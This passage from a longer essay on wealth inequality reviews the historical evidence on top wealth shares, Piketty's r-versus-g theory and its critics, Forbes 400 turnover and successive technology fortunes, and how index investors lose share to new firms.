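Studies of Swedish wealth inequality reach different conclusions. *Wealth inequality in Sweden 1750–1900* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2018) used probate inventories and found that inequality grew from the mid-eighteenth century, most sharply in the late nineteenth. *Wealth Concentration over the Path of Development* (Roine and Waldenström, 2009) used a series that starts in 1873 and found little change during early industrialisation.

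In Finland, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 87 per cent in 1850 to 71 per cent in 1910, as industry began to grow quickly. Peaceful industrialisation therefore did not always concentrate wealth, even when taxes were low.

### The great fall after 1914

The top 1 per cent's share of French estates had fallen from 55 to 30 per cent by 1947, and by 1994 it was 21 per cent. Among living British adults, the top 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent of wealth before the First World War and 16 per cent around 1980.

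Piketty attributes the early losses to inflation, failed foreign investments and the Depression as well as physical destruction. Between 1913 and 1950 prices rose an average of 13 per cent a year in France and 17 per cent in Germany. At the French rate, a bond paying a fixed number of francs lost about 99 per cent of its real value over the period. The rich lost a larger share of their wealth than others because they owned more financial assets. In Britain, for example, figures that Alfani cites show that the rich surname dynasties Cummins studied lost well over half their wealth around the First World War, while the general population lost 38 per cent.

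High taxes then made it harder to rebuild large fortunes. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from below 10 per cent just before the First World War to 97.5 per cent in 1945. In France, top incomes fell between 1914 and 1945 because income from capital collapsed. The highest earners' share of wages stayed about the same.

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states and deadly pandemics. In one of his examples, Japan had lost a quarter of its physical capital by September 1945.

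Violent shocks do not always make wealth more equal. The Italian plague of 1630 did not, and neither did most early modern wars. It is harder to tell whether wealth can become much more equal without such shocks. The top 1 per cent's share of British estates fell by 48.7 percentage points between 1914 and 1979, but only 10.5 points of that fall occurred during the world wars. The richest 1 per cent's share also fell in Sweden, which stayed out of both wars. Scheidel's defenders can reply that the wars left behind high taxes, and that neutral countries also armed and taxed. Neither point explains why wealth became more equal in Finland before 1910.

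### Homes and pensions

Another explanation is that ordinary people acquired wealth. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, studied six Western countries and found that housing and pension savings grew from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three quarters. He considers this more important than wars or taxes.

Suppose the top 1 per cent own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. If everyone else's wealth quadruples and the top 1 per cent's stays the same, the top share falls from 60 to 27 per cent without the rich losing any wealth.

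In Britain, though, the rich also became poorer. Alvaredo and colleagues estimate that average wealth per adult, adjusted for inflation, was little higher in 1980 than in 1920. Over those years the top 1 per cent's share fell by more than half, so the average fortune in that group must have shrunk by roughly as much. Their estimates exclude private pensions, so they understate what other people gained.

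Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class?*, found that after 1950 wealth in England was redistributed only within the richest 30 per cent, and that the median person died with almost nothing throughout the twentieth century. Probate records omit houses that couples own jointly, so they miss some middle-class wealth. But even after Cummins converted his figures from individuals to households, the poorest 60 per cent never held more than 12 per cent of the total.

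The top shares of wealth look much lower if wealth includes rights to state pensions. On Waldenström's figures, including them reduces the top 1 per cent's share from about 35 to 20 per cent in the United States and from 20 to 10 per cent in Sweden. However, people cannot sell these rights or use them to buy a company, so the rights provide security but little flexible influence.

### Testing the theory of *r* and *g*

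Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2019), in *The Rate of Return on Everything*, estimated returns on housing, shares, bonds and bills in 16 rich countries since 1870. The overall return averaged about twice the rate of economic growth. It exceeded growth by about five percentage points a year before the Second World War, excluding the First World War, and by about two in the 1970s. It fell below growth only in and around the world wars.

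*r* was therefore usually above *g* in the peaceful decades after 1945, when top shares were still falling. Taxes may explain why they fell. An investor who earns 7 per cent and pays 90 per cent of it in tax keeps only 0.7 per cent, well below the growth rate. If so, Piketty's theory could still be right, but whether top shares rise or fall depends heavily on politics.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2015), in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, give politics and institutions a much larger role than Piketty does. They compared countries over time and found no sign that a wider gap between *r* and *g* raised the top 1 per cent's share of income. Because they used income data, this tests a theory about wealth only indirectly, but few countries had wealth series long enough for a direct test.

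Piketty also predicted that slower growth would raise total wealth relative to income. In his formula, this ratio equals the net saving rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 10 per cent of their income after replacing worn-out capital, a fall in growth from 2 to 1 per cent eventually doubles wealth from five to ten years' income. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith objected in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?* (2015) that people would not keep saving this share as replacement costs rose. Suppose they instead save 25 per cent of output before replacement, and capital wears out at 5 per cent a year. The same slowdown then raises capital only from 3.6 to 4.2 years' output.

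When capital grows, the return on each unit falls, so its owners do not necessarily receive a larger share of income. How far the return falls depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital grows by 10 per cent relative to output. If the elasticity is 1.5, capital replaces workers fairly easily, so the return falls by about 6 per cent and the owners' share of income rises by 3 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital mostly complements workers, so the return falls by 17 per cent and the owners' share falls by 9 per cent.

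Piketty thought that the elasticity was above 1 over the long run. In a reply described in Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty*, the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that returns fall by proportionately more than capital grows, so accumulation partly corrects itself. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), he also found that housing accounted for the long-run increase in capital's share of income since the 1940s. This is evidence against the idea that machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, because a rise in the value of housing does not displace workers.

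Waldenström's longer series shows little evidence of a general rise in capital's share of national income. The share stayed at about 15 per cent in France and 20 per cent in Britain and the United States for most of the past century, though it rose slightly in the United States after 1990. In Sweden it fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Owners as a class therefore gained no lasting advantage over workers from twentieth-century technologies, although some owners gained enormously.

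### The partial rise since 1980

Top shares stopped falling around 1980. In Britain the top 1 per cent's share of estates was almost the same in 2013 as in 1980, although its share of wealth among the living has risen somewhat. In the United States concentration has clearly increased, but researchers disagree about how much.

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, inferred wealth from investment income, assuming that rich and poor people earn the same return on the same type of asset. They found that the top 0.1 per cent's share of wealth rose from 7 per cent in the late 1970s to 22 per cent in 2012. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2023), in *Top Wealth in America*, found that the rich earn higher interest rates, so their interest income implies less wealth. An income of $20,000 in interest implies $1 million of bonds at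 2 per cent, but only $500,000 at 4 per cent. They estimated the top 0.1 per cent's share at about 16 per cent in 2016.

A similar dispute concerns income. Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, found that the top 1 per cent's share of income after taxes and government benefits had changed little since the 1960s, while Piketty, Saez and Zucman found a substantial rise. They disagree largely about who receives the income not reported on tax returns. Even if Auten and Splinter are right, the top share of wealth could still have risen, because stock prices can grow faster than the income shareholders receive.

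The Federal Reserve estimates wealth shares by combining household surveys with national balance sheets. *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) puts the top 1 per cent's share of US household wealth at 30.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.7 per cent a year later. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports a further rise to the highest level since the series began in 1989, when the share was about 23 per cent. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent has grown by 68 per cent.

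Rising share prices account for much of the recent increase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). A sustained fall in share prices could therefore reverse part of that increase.

### How fast top groups gained, and who was in them

To make changes in top shares comparable, the table shows how much faster or slower the top group's wealth grew each year than everyone else's.

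| Record | Top share at start and end | Top group's yearly growth compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Average of France, Britain and Sweden, top 10 per cent, 1810–1910 | 82 to 90 per cent | 0.7 points faster |
| French estates, top 1 per cent, 1807–1913 | 43 to 55 per cent | 0.4 points faster |
| Parisian estates, top 1 per cent, 1867–1913 | 53 to 72 per cent | 1.8 points faster |
| British estates, top 1 per cent, 1895–1914 | 69 to 67 per cent | 0.5 points slower |
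| Finland, top 10 per cent, 1850–1910 | 87 to 71 per cent | 1.7 points slower |
| French estates, top 1 per cent, 1913–47 | 55 to 30 per cent | 3.1 points slower |
| British estates, top 1 per cent, 1914–79 | 67 to 19 per cent | 3.4 points slower |
| United States, top 1 per cent, 1989–2026 | 23 to 32.5 per cent | 1.3 points faster |

Even the fastest of these rises was much slower than the gap between *r* and *g* would have allowed. If the French top 1 per cent had increased their share by 5 per cent a year from 1807, they would have owned everything within eighteen years. Most of the potential gain must have been spent, been lost on bad investments or left the group as families divided their estates.

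These modest gains did not necessarily go to families that were already rich. Piketty and colleagues found that nobles became more common among the owners of the largest Parisian estates until 1847, partly because the restored monarchy had paid nearly a billion francs to people who fled the Revolution and lost their property. Nobles then became steadily less common, even as large industrial and financial fortunes drove up the top 1 per cent's share from the 1860s.

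In 1902 nobles were less than 1 per cent of the population but still made up about 13 per cent of the top 1 per cent of estates and more than a quarter of the top 0.1 per cent. In the middle of the nineteenth century the wealthiest people who died were typically in their fifties. By 1900–13 they were typically in their seventies and eighties, and many had retired to live on the income from their capital.

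## Rich lists and the fortunes made from new technologies

Lists of the richest people give names as well as amounts, so researchers can check whether a rising top share belongs to old families or new ones. *Forbes* has ranked the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. The list covers a tiny group, who owned about 2.2 per cent of American household wealth in 2013, but large fortunes from new industries appear on it within a few years.

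### How the lists are made

Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, describe how Forbes estimates fortunes. Its reporters use company filings, court records and interviews to add up each candidate's shares, property, yachts and other visible assets, then subtract any debts they can find. They value a private company by comparing its sales or profits with those of similar listed companies. Bloomberg publishes a rival ranking of the 500 richest people in the world and updates it daily. It has identified very few billionaires whom Forbes had missed.

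Reporters can easily value a founder's large block of shares in one company, but they struggle to trace the mixture of assets that heirs tend to own, so rich lists probably understate inherited wealth. Debts are also harder to see than shares. When US tax researchers compared Forbes estimates with the estate tax returns of people who had died, the estates were worth about half as much on average, partly because Forbes often counts a couple's joint assets. The researchers also found 26 people who had been rich enough for the list but had never appeared on it.

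The minimum fortune needed to make the Forbes 400 was $75 million in 1982 and about $1.5 billion in 2014. It reached $4.4 billion in 2026, according to *It Now Takes $4.4B To Make the Forbes 400* (2026). A family can drop off the list without losing its share of wealth when its fortune is divided among heirs. Thirty heirs with just under $1.5 billion each in 2014 would have owned almost $45 billion together, but none of them would have made the list.

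### How many stayed

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) tracks the 1982 list, whose members came from 297 families. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) tracks the households on the 1983 list. The table converts their results and the figure from Zheng's study into average yearly rates of loss.

| Group followed | Period | Still on the list | Average loss a year |
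|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (Arnott and colleagues) | 1982–2014 | 34 of 400 | 7.4 per cent |
| Households (Gomez) | 1983–2017 | Under 10 per cent | At least 6.5 per cent |
| Families (Arnott and colleagues) | 1982–2014 | 69 of 297 | 4.5 per cent |
| Members with family on the later list (Zheng) | 1982–2018 | 20 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| The 1982 families' share of the list's wealth (Arnott and colleagues) | 1982–2014 | 39 per cent | 2.9 per cent |

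In a typical year about 12 per cent of members drop out, but many return. About a fifth of the 1,488 people whom Korom and colleagues studied dropped out more than once. Some of the exits are deaths, since the average member in 1982 was 62.

Earlier fortunes did worse. Arnott and colleagues used lists of the 25 to 30 richest Americans that the writer Kevin Phillips had collected for 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968. Families on the 1918 list held 66 per cent of the wealth of the top 30 in 1930, 33 per cent in 1957, 16 per cent in 1968, 5 per cent in 1982 and none by 2014.

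Arnott and colleagues estimate that the 1918 families' fortunes shrank by about 4 per cent a year relative to GDP per head. They consider this estimate cautious, because they assume that a family that never made the Forbes list had wealth just below the cut-off. But if a fortune was divided among dozens of heirs, each could fall below the cut-off while together they held far more than that amount. Heirs with other surnames are also easy to miss. No millionaire attended a reunion of 120 Vanderbilt heirs in 1973, yet Korom and colleagues report that the Burdens, a branch of the same family, had multiplied their part of the railway fortune.

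### A smaller slice of a longer list of billions

Arnott and colleagues conclude that the rich get poorer once they have made their money. Most of the 1982 families did get poorer relative to the other people on the list, but as a group they do not seem to have got poorer relative to the country.

Kaplan and Rauh's *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth Among the Richest Americans, 1982-2012* puts the total wealth of the Forbes 400 at $92 billion in 1982. By 2013 the list's total was about $2 trillion. If the 1982 families still held 39 per cent of that, they had about $800 billion, more than eight times the 1982 total. US GDP grew about fivefold over the same years, before adjusting for inflation. So the 69 families that stayed on the list were worth more relative to GDP than all 297 families had been in 1982, even if the other 228 had lost everything. Household wealth grew faster than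 GDP, so the gain in their share of wealth was smaller and may have been close to zero.

A few families account for much of this. The Waltons, who own a large part of Walmart, had $140 billion in 2014, roughly a sixth of the group's total. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Billionaire Bonanza 2018 Report* (2018) found that the fortunes of the Waltons, the Kochs and the Mars family had together grown by nearly 6,000 per cent since 1982. The models with separate random returns predict this pattern, in which most families fall behind and a few gain enormously. People who already owned shares also did unusually well over the period, because share prices were very low in 1982.

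Gomez's work supports this. Between 1983 and 2017 the top 400's share of national wealth grew by about 4.2 per cent a year. Gomez attributes 1.9 percentage points of this to people already on the list, whose fortunes grew faster than the nation's wealth, and 2.3 points to newcomers replacing them. Suppose a founder whose fortune has risen from $1 billion to $5 billion replaces someone with $2 billion. The list's total wealth rises by $3 billion, although nobody who was already on it has gained anything. The 1.9 points include the gains of people who joined after 1983 as well as those of the original families, because each year's newcomers count as existing members the following year.

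### Heirs slide, founders soar or crash

Korom and colleagues count anyone who built on a family business as an heir. By that definition, heirs made up 58 per cent of the list in 1982 and 33 per cent in 2013. The average age of the businesses behind the fortunes fell from 97 years to 48.

Yet in any given year an heir was about 40 per cent less likely to drop off the list than a founder of similar age and wealth in the same industry. Heirs did slip down the ranking, by about three places a year more than founders. Korom and colleagues suspect that professional management, tax planning and keeping control of family firms helped heirs stay on the list, but they cannot confirm this with their data. Founders' fortunes were more volatile, perhaps because more of their money was in a single company.

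Arnott and colleagues found a steeper decline among heirs at the very top. Among people who had been in the top 30, founders lost 1.1 per cent of their share of the list's wealth each year, their children's generation lost 3.2 per cent and their grandchildren's generation lost 6 per cent. At 6 per cent a year, a share halves in about eleven years. The two studies are compatible, because a billionaire can lose half of a very large fortune and still be on the list.

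Turnover has slowed since the 1980s, even though computing and the internet created new fortunes. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, linked the list's members into family dynasties and found that the correlation between a family's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families also entered the top 100. Gomez found that newcomers' contribution to the growth of the top share fell from 3.2 points a year in the 1980s to 1.5 in the 2010s. About half of this fall came from fortunes becoming less volatile, and the other half from a widening gap between the richest people and everyone below them, which made the top harder to reach. Some of the early turnover may also have been spurious, because Forbes was still getting better at finding rich people.

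### Four waves of technology

Arnott and colleagues name the ten richest American families of 1918. Six of them, the Rockefellers, Fricks, Carnegies, Harknesses, Vanderbilts and Harrimans, owed their fortunes mainly to railways, steel or oil. None of the six founders was born rich. Andrew Carnegie's father was a weaver, John D. Rockefeller's was a travelling salesman, and Cornelius Vanderbilt's was a farmer and boatman. Stephen Harkness began as an apprentice harness-maker. Henry Frick and E. H. Harriman also started with little money, but Frick had a rich grandfather and Harriman had a rich uncle.

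Only one of the ten families, the Fords, had made its money from cars, and none had made it from electricity. Henry Ford grew up on a reasonably prosperous farm. The car industry also made an old fortune much larger. The du Ponts had been making gunpowder since 1802, but they recognised the new technology in time, and by 1929 their company owned 36 per cent of General Motors, according to *The Oligarchy Virus*.

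Computing took longer to produce many of the largest fortunes. Kaplan and Rauh found that computer businesses produced 3 per cent of the fortunes on the 1982 list, 5 per cent in 1992, 13 per cent in 2001 and 12 per cent in 2011. Those fortunes made up 20 per cent of the list's total value in 2011. Energy's share of the number of fortunes fell from 21 to 10 per cent over the same period. The rise of technology fortunes was uneven, as dozens of technology billionaires joined the list around 1999 and 2000, and some earlier members returned when the bubble burst.

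Most of the new entrants had grown up comfortable rather than poor. Between 1982 and 2011, the proportion of members who grew up in wealthy families fell from 60 to 32 per cent, while the proportion from poor families stayed at about 20 per cent. The proportion who grew up with what Kaplan and Rauh call "some wealth" rose. This group includes Bill Gates, whose father co-founded a successful law firm. Kaplan and Rauh think the group grew because its families could pay for education. Outside the United States, the proportion of billionaires who grew up with no wealth rose from under 30 per cent in 1987 to over 50 per cent in 2012.

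Eight of the ten richest Americans in 2026 made their fortunes in computing or the internet, according to the Forbes list reproduced in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026). Seven of the eight grew up in professional or managerial families, and Larry Ellison of Oracle grew up in a modest household in Chicago. The other two of the ten are Elon Musk, whose wealth is mostly in rockets and cars, and the investor Warren Buffett. None of the ten is an heir, but Forbes ranks individuals, so a family fortune split among heirs can rank below a smaller one held by one person. In 2014 the Walton family's combined fortune was the largest in the country, well above Bill Gates's $80 billion.

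The 2026 list has 34 newcomers, of whom more than ten made their money in AI. Acosta Argote (2026) reports in *Así está el listado de los multimillonarios estadounidenses más jóvenes* that the youngest members include people connected with OpenAI, Anthropic, Surge AI and Cognition. It is too early to say how many of the AI founders grew up rich, comfortable or poor.

| Technology | Place among top fortunes | Founders' backgrounds |
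|---|---|---|
| Railways, steel and oil | 6 of the top 10 families in 1918 | Four poor or modest, two with rich relatives |
| Cars and electricity | 1 of the top 10 families in 1918, from cars | Ford comfortable; the du Ponts, who invested in cars, already rich |
| Computing and the internet | 3 per cent of the list in 1982, 12 per cent in 2011; 8 of the top 10 people in 2026 | Of those eight, seven comfortable and one modest |
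| AI | More than 10 of the 34 newcomers in 2026 | No count yet |

These counts are only roughly comparable, because a family or firm often belongs to more than one wave. Jensen Huang, for example, founded Nvidia as a graphics-chip company in 1993 but owes most of his $199 billion fortune to AI.

So far the AI boom has done more for people who were already very rich than for newcomers. All of the 2026 top ten were billionaires before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The list's total rose from $6.6 trillion to $8 trillion in a year, and Musk, whose fortune doubled to $908 billion, received about a third of the increase. Half of the $8 trillion belongs to 20 people, according to ПРАЙМ's *Forbes* (2026). The 34 newcomers could have qualified with a combined $150 billion, or about 2 per cent of the total. Their share may grow, however, since their companies are young and computing's share of the list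 was still small in 1992.

### The Rockefellers' share

The Rockefellers appear on enough rich lists for their wealth to be tracked over almost a century. The table uses figures from Arnott and colleagues to compare their listed wealth, not adjusted for inflation, with US GDP.

| Year | Family members counted | Wealth | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | John D. Rockefeller | $1.35 billion | 1.9 per cent |
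| 1982 | 13 people on the Forbes list | About $2.8 billion | 0.08 per cent |
| 2014 | David Rockefeller | About $3 billion | 0.02 per cent |

If national wealth was about four times GDP at both ends of the period, the family's share of it fell from roughly half of 1 per cent to 0.004 per cent. That is a fall of about 99 per cent, or nearly 5 per cent a year, even though the dollar value of the listed fortune more than doubled. Arnott and colleagues give a slower rate, 3.6 per cent, because they compare the fortune with GDP *per head* and so leave out population growth.

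The 2014 figure omits every Rockefeller whose fortune was too small for the list. But even if those relatives together owned three times as much as David did, the family would still have lost about 96 per cent of its share, which is too much for division among heirs to explain.

The du Ponts' share of wealth fell almost as quickly. *The Oligarchy Virus* puts it at 1 per cent or more of the nation's wealth in 1929 and a tenth of 1 per cent in 1982, a fall of just over 4 per cent a year. Share prices were near a peak in 1929, so the first figure may overstate the family's wealth. Thirty du Ponts were on the list in 1982, but none has been on it since 1999. Buying into General Motors had given the family a large share in one wave of new technology but did not secure them a share in the next.

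### Spending, gifts, tax or poor returns

Arnott and colleagues list ten drains on a fortune, including spending, charity, income tax, estate tax, fees, bad investments and the number of heirs. If each cost an illustrative 1 per cent a year, a 5 per cent return would become a 5 per cent loss, and the fortune would halve in 14 years. Division among heirs does not belong with the others, since it takes nothing from the family as a whole.

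Their comparison with an ordinary investment portfolio is more informative. A fund with 60 per cent in shares of large American companies and 40 per cent in bonds would have grown 28-fold between 1982 and 2014, before tax and with nothing spent. They estimate that the average 1982 family's fortune grew sixfold. The gap of about 5 percentage points a year includes everything the families spent, gave away, paid in tax or lost through poor investments. Rich lists record only the size of a fortune, so they cannot separate these causes.

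They do suggest that the typical family could have kept pace with the economy. An investor who bought an index of large American shares in 1982 and spent all the dividends would still have had 18 times the original sum in 2014, while GDP had grown fivefold. Capital gains and estate taxes would have reduced that sum, and nobody in 1982 could count on such a boom.

Gifts can also reduce a family's share of wealth more than they reduce its influence. Rockefeller gave hundreds of millions of dollars to a university, a medical institute and a foundation. That money no longer counts towards the family's fortune, but his son and later a grandson chaired the foundation's board.

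## Investment records and whether owners can copy the best returns

A share index, like the one that outpaced the American economy after 1982, includes every firm on a list, usually weighted by market value. Buying all the shares in an index is about as close as an ordinary owner can get to copying everybody at once. An investor who owns 1 per cent of every firm also owns 1 per cent of the successful ones, and so doesn't have to guess which firms will succeed.

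An index of listed firms, though, leaves out homes, farmland, private companies and, most importantly here, firms that nobody has founded yet. When such a firm is later founded and listed, the investor has to buy its shares at the market price, and any earlier gain has gone to its founders and early backers.

### How an index investor grows richer and loses share

Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, build a model of this loss. It works as follows.

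1. New firms appear and take business from existing ones.
2. A small number of people own the new firms, and investors could not buy a stake in them beforehand.
3. The new firms join the market, whose total value therefore rises faster than the value of the old firms.
4. To keep holding the whole market, the index investor sells some old shares to pay for new ones, and ends up with a smaller fraction of every firm.

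Suppose all listed firms are worth $1,000 billion and an investor owns 1 per cent of each, or $10 billion. Over ten years the value of those firms rises to $1,300 billion, and new firms worth $300 billion join them. If the investor has spent all the dividends, the holding is now worth $13 billion. To spread it across the whole market, the investor has to sell about $2.4 billion of shares in the old firms and buy shares in the new ones. The investor is 30 per cent richer but owns 0.81 per cent of the market instead of 1 per cent.

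This gap appears in American dividends. Between about 1960 and 2010, total dividends grew roughly 2 percentage points a year faster than dividends per share on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If an investor had spent every dividend, their share of the market would have shrunk at about that rate. Gârleanu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to new companies entering the index. Some of it may instead come from established companies selling new shares, for example to build a factory. The investor's share then shrinks because other people saved more, rather than because they had new ideas.

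The investor can also maintain a constant share by saving. In the example, reinvesting $3 billion of dividends over the decade, or about 2.6 per cent of the fortune a year, would have kept the share at 1 per cent. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 compensated shareholders for the risk of displacement. Displacement reduces how much an owner can spend without losing share, but the owner can still maintain a constant share.

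### Older firms when computing arrived

The arrival of computers was hard on American shareholders. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that listed companies were worth 113 per cent of GDP in 1968 but only 45 per cent in 1974. Their value stayed near that level for a decade, then climbed to 132 per cent by 1996. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996.

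*The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) argues that computing caused both the fall and the recovery. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and investors could see that large companies would be slow to adapt, so share prices fell at once. The companies that would gain from computing were not yet on the market (Microsoft first sold shares to the public in 1986), so their value did not offset the losses. If this is right, investors saw the threat more than ten years ahead but could not yet buy shares in the companies that would replace the ones they owned.

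The oil shock of 1973 is the obvious alternative explanation for the crash. Jovanovic replies that shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no further than others, while the worst losses were in industries that relied heavily on information technology. This is suggestive, but it assumes that investors in 1973 had remarkable foresight, and nobody can observe what they expected. The small contribution of the 1968 companies to the later boom is firmer evidence because it does not depend on what caused the crash.

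Owners could have limited their losses by holding the whole market, including small companies, instead of only the largest firms. Between 1974 and 1982, shares in small listed companies outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four. Jovanovic thinks this was probably because the larger firms resisted the new technology.

Jovanovic also followed the companies that had listed before 1935. Their share of the market fell by 2.2 per cent a year until the early 1970s and by 3.4 per cent a year after 1974. At these rates, companies that had once made up the entire market would have held a little under a fifth of it by 1998. Their shareholders may have kept a larger share, because they could reinvest dividends and takeover payments in younger companies.

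A good position in one technology could last for decades. The companies that listed in the 1920s, the era of electricity and cars, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998. The companies that listed in the 1970s were worth only slightly more, although investment in the 1970s had been nearly four times as large as in the 1920s.

### Gains that nobody can buy in advance

An owner who fears displacement would like to buy a stake today in companies that other people will start in thirty years. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009) explains that no market for such stakes exists because many of the future founders are too young to sell anything or have not been born. In the paper's model, the share of output that goes to today's firms eventually approaches zero.

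They looked for signs of this in American household surveys from 1984 to 2003. If generations shared the gains from innovation fully, the spending of people who were already adults in 1975, for example, should have kept pace with total spending per head. It did not, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test captures more than losses on shares, because new technology can also make older workers' skills obsolete.

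In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) apply the idea to people of the same generation. Their "inventors" include founders, start-up employees, venture capitalists and executives, who keep part of the value of each new project even when a listed company carries it out. Nobody can sell a claim on ideas they have not had yet, partly because no contract can force a person to stay and be inventive.

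Suppose that each year inventors receive 1 per cent of all wealth, and one household in 200 has a successful idea. That household's share roughly triples, while the other 199 each lose 1 per cent of theirs. The average share does not change, but about 86 per cent of households would go thirty years without a successful idea and lose a quarter of their share.

This example follows Kogan and colleagues in assuming that richer households have proportionally more valuable ideas. They assume this to keep the mathematics manageable, and note that the rich would otherwise gain less from innovation. The assumption matters a great deal for old fortunes. If every successful idea were worth twice the average household's wealth, a family with 1,000 times the average would give up ten times the average each year and win back twice the average once in 200 years. Its share would fall by almost 1 per cent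 a year, with or without a successful idea.

A group with 1 per cent of the wealth and 1 per cent of the people could expect to produce about 1 per cent of the founders, and so to keep its share of wealth. A dynasty's share of wealth is far larger than its share of people. Although it can copy a founder's investments, it cannot produce founders in proportion to its wealth, so to keep its share it has to buy into other people's companies early and cheaply enough.

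Shares in companies with many opportunities to use new technology offer some protection against displacement, because they tend to rise when such technology arrives. Investors value that insurance, so they bid the shares up and accept lower average returns. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, treat the whole financial industry as a costly way to share the risk of displacement.

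### The few shares that produce most of the gains

Even among listed companies, copying the best investors by choosing individual shares is very hard. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculated the return on 29,754 American shares between 1926 and 2025. The average return over a share's time on the market was above 30,000 per cent, but the median was −6.9 per cent. A share can lose at most 100 per cent of its value but can gain any amount, so a few enormous gains pull up the average.

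Shareholders in American companies earned $91 trillion more over the century than they would have earned on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. Half of that gain came from 46 of some 29,000 companies. About 59 per cent of companies did worse than Treasury bills, and the best 3.7 per cent account for the entire net gain. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* also summarises worldwide data for 1991–2020, in which 2.4 per cent of companies produced all of the net gain.

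Gains have become more concentrated. The top 89 companies produced half the total between 1926 and 2016, while the top 13 did so from 2017 to 2025, when Nvidia alone produced 9 per cent. More than half of all the dollar gains since 1926 came in that second period, so its largest gainers also account for a large share of the long-run total.

Even Altria, the tobacco company with the highest return of all, earned an unspectacular 16.5 per cent a year. Vulcan Materials earned 14.0 per cent, and after a hundred years a dollar invested in Altria had grown to almost nine times as much as a dollar invested in Vulcan. *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) reproduces Bessembinder's remark to CNBC that picking out such companies afterwards is very different from picking them out beforehand.

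These odds are poor for a family with its whole fortune in one company, but they hardly matter to an index investor. All $91 trillion came after the companies had joined the market, and anyone who held shares in every company received a proportionate part of it. Public shareholders still made immense gains on new technology, though displacement cost them the gains made before listing.

### Whether the rich earn better returns

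If rich people regularly earned higher returns than anyone else could, smaller owners' share of wealth would shrink however sensibly they invested. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used twelve years of Norwegian tax records and found that richer people did earn higher returns. Returns also varied widely between people who held the same narrow type of asset, so the choice between shares and savings accounts did not fully explain the differences.

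Some people earned higher returns year after year. In an earlier version of the Norwegian study, these lasting personal differences made up 60 per cent of the variation in returns that the researchers could explain. They could reflect skill, a good family business or a lasting taste for risk. Parents passed the advantage on only weakly, so a family could not rely on it to stay rich for generations.

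Detailed Swedish records of each household's assets suggest that the rich earn higher returns mainly because they take more risk. An early version of *Rich Pickings?*, by Calvet, Bach and Sodini, found that the richest 1 per cent earned about 4 percentage points a year more on their financial wealth than the median household, and that skill and inside knowledge added little. Risky assets made up 21 per cent of the median household's portfolio and 95 per cent of the portfolio of the top 0.01 per cent, according to figures from the same researchers quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. If risky assets return 6 points a year more than safe ones, that difference in holdings alone is worth about 4.4 points a year.

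The published version, by Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), puts the expected return of the top 0.01 per cent at roughly the safe interest rate plus the usual extra return on shares, which is about what an index fund offers. The very rich also take large risks on particular companies. These risks make some of them far richer and others poorer, but the unusually good or bad returns do not persist from year to year. Most of their average advantage is therefore open to anyone who can afford to see their investments halve in value in a bad year, which rules out households that might need their savings for rent.

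American university endowments provide stronger evidence for an advantage of size. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Piketty's finding that larger endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to their ability to hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. A research team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion fund but 10 per cent of a $100 million one. If the team raises returns by one percentage point, the larger fund gains $100 million a year, while the smaller one gains $1 million, far less than the team costs.

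The ranking alone cannot show how much of the difference came from scale, because large endowments may also have taken more risk or put more money into hard-to-sell assets during three decades when both raised returns. But the Swedish result does not rule out a real advantage for the largest institutions, since wealthy universities and wealthy households invest differently.

### Growth inside private companies

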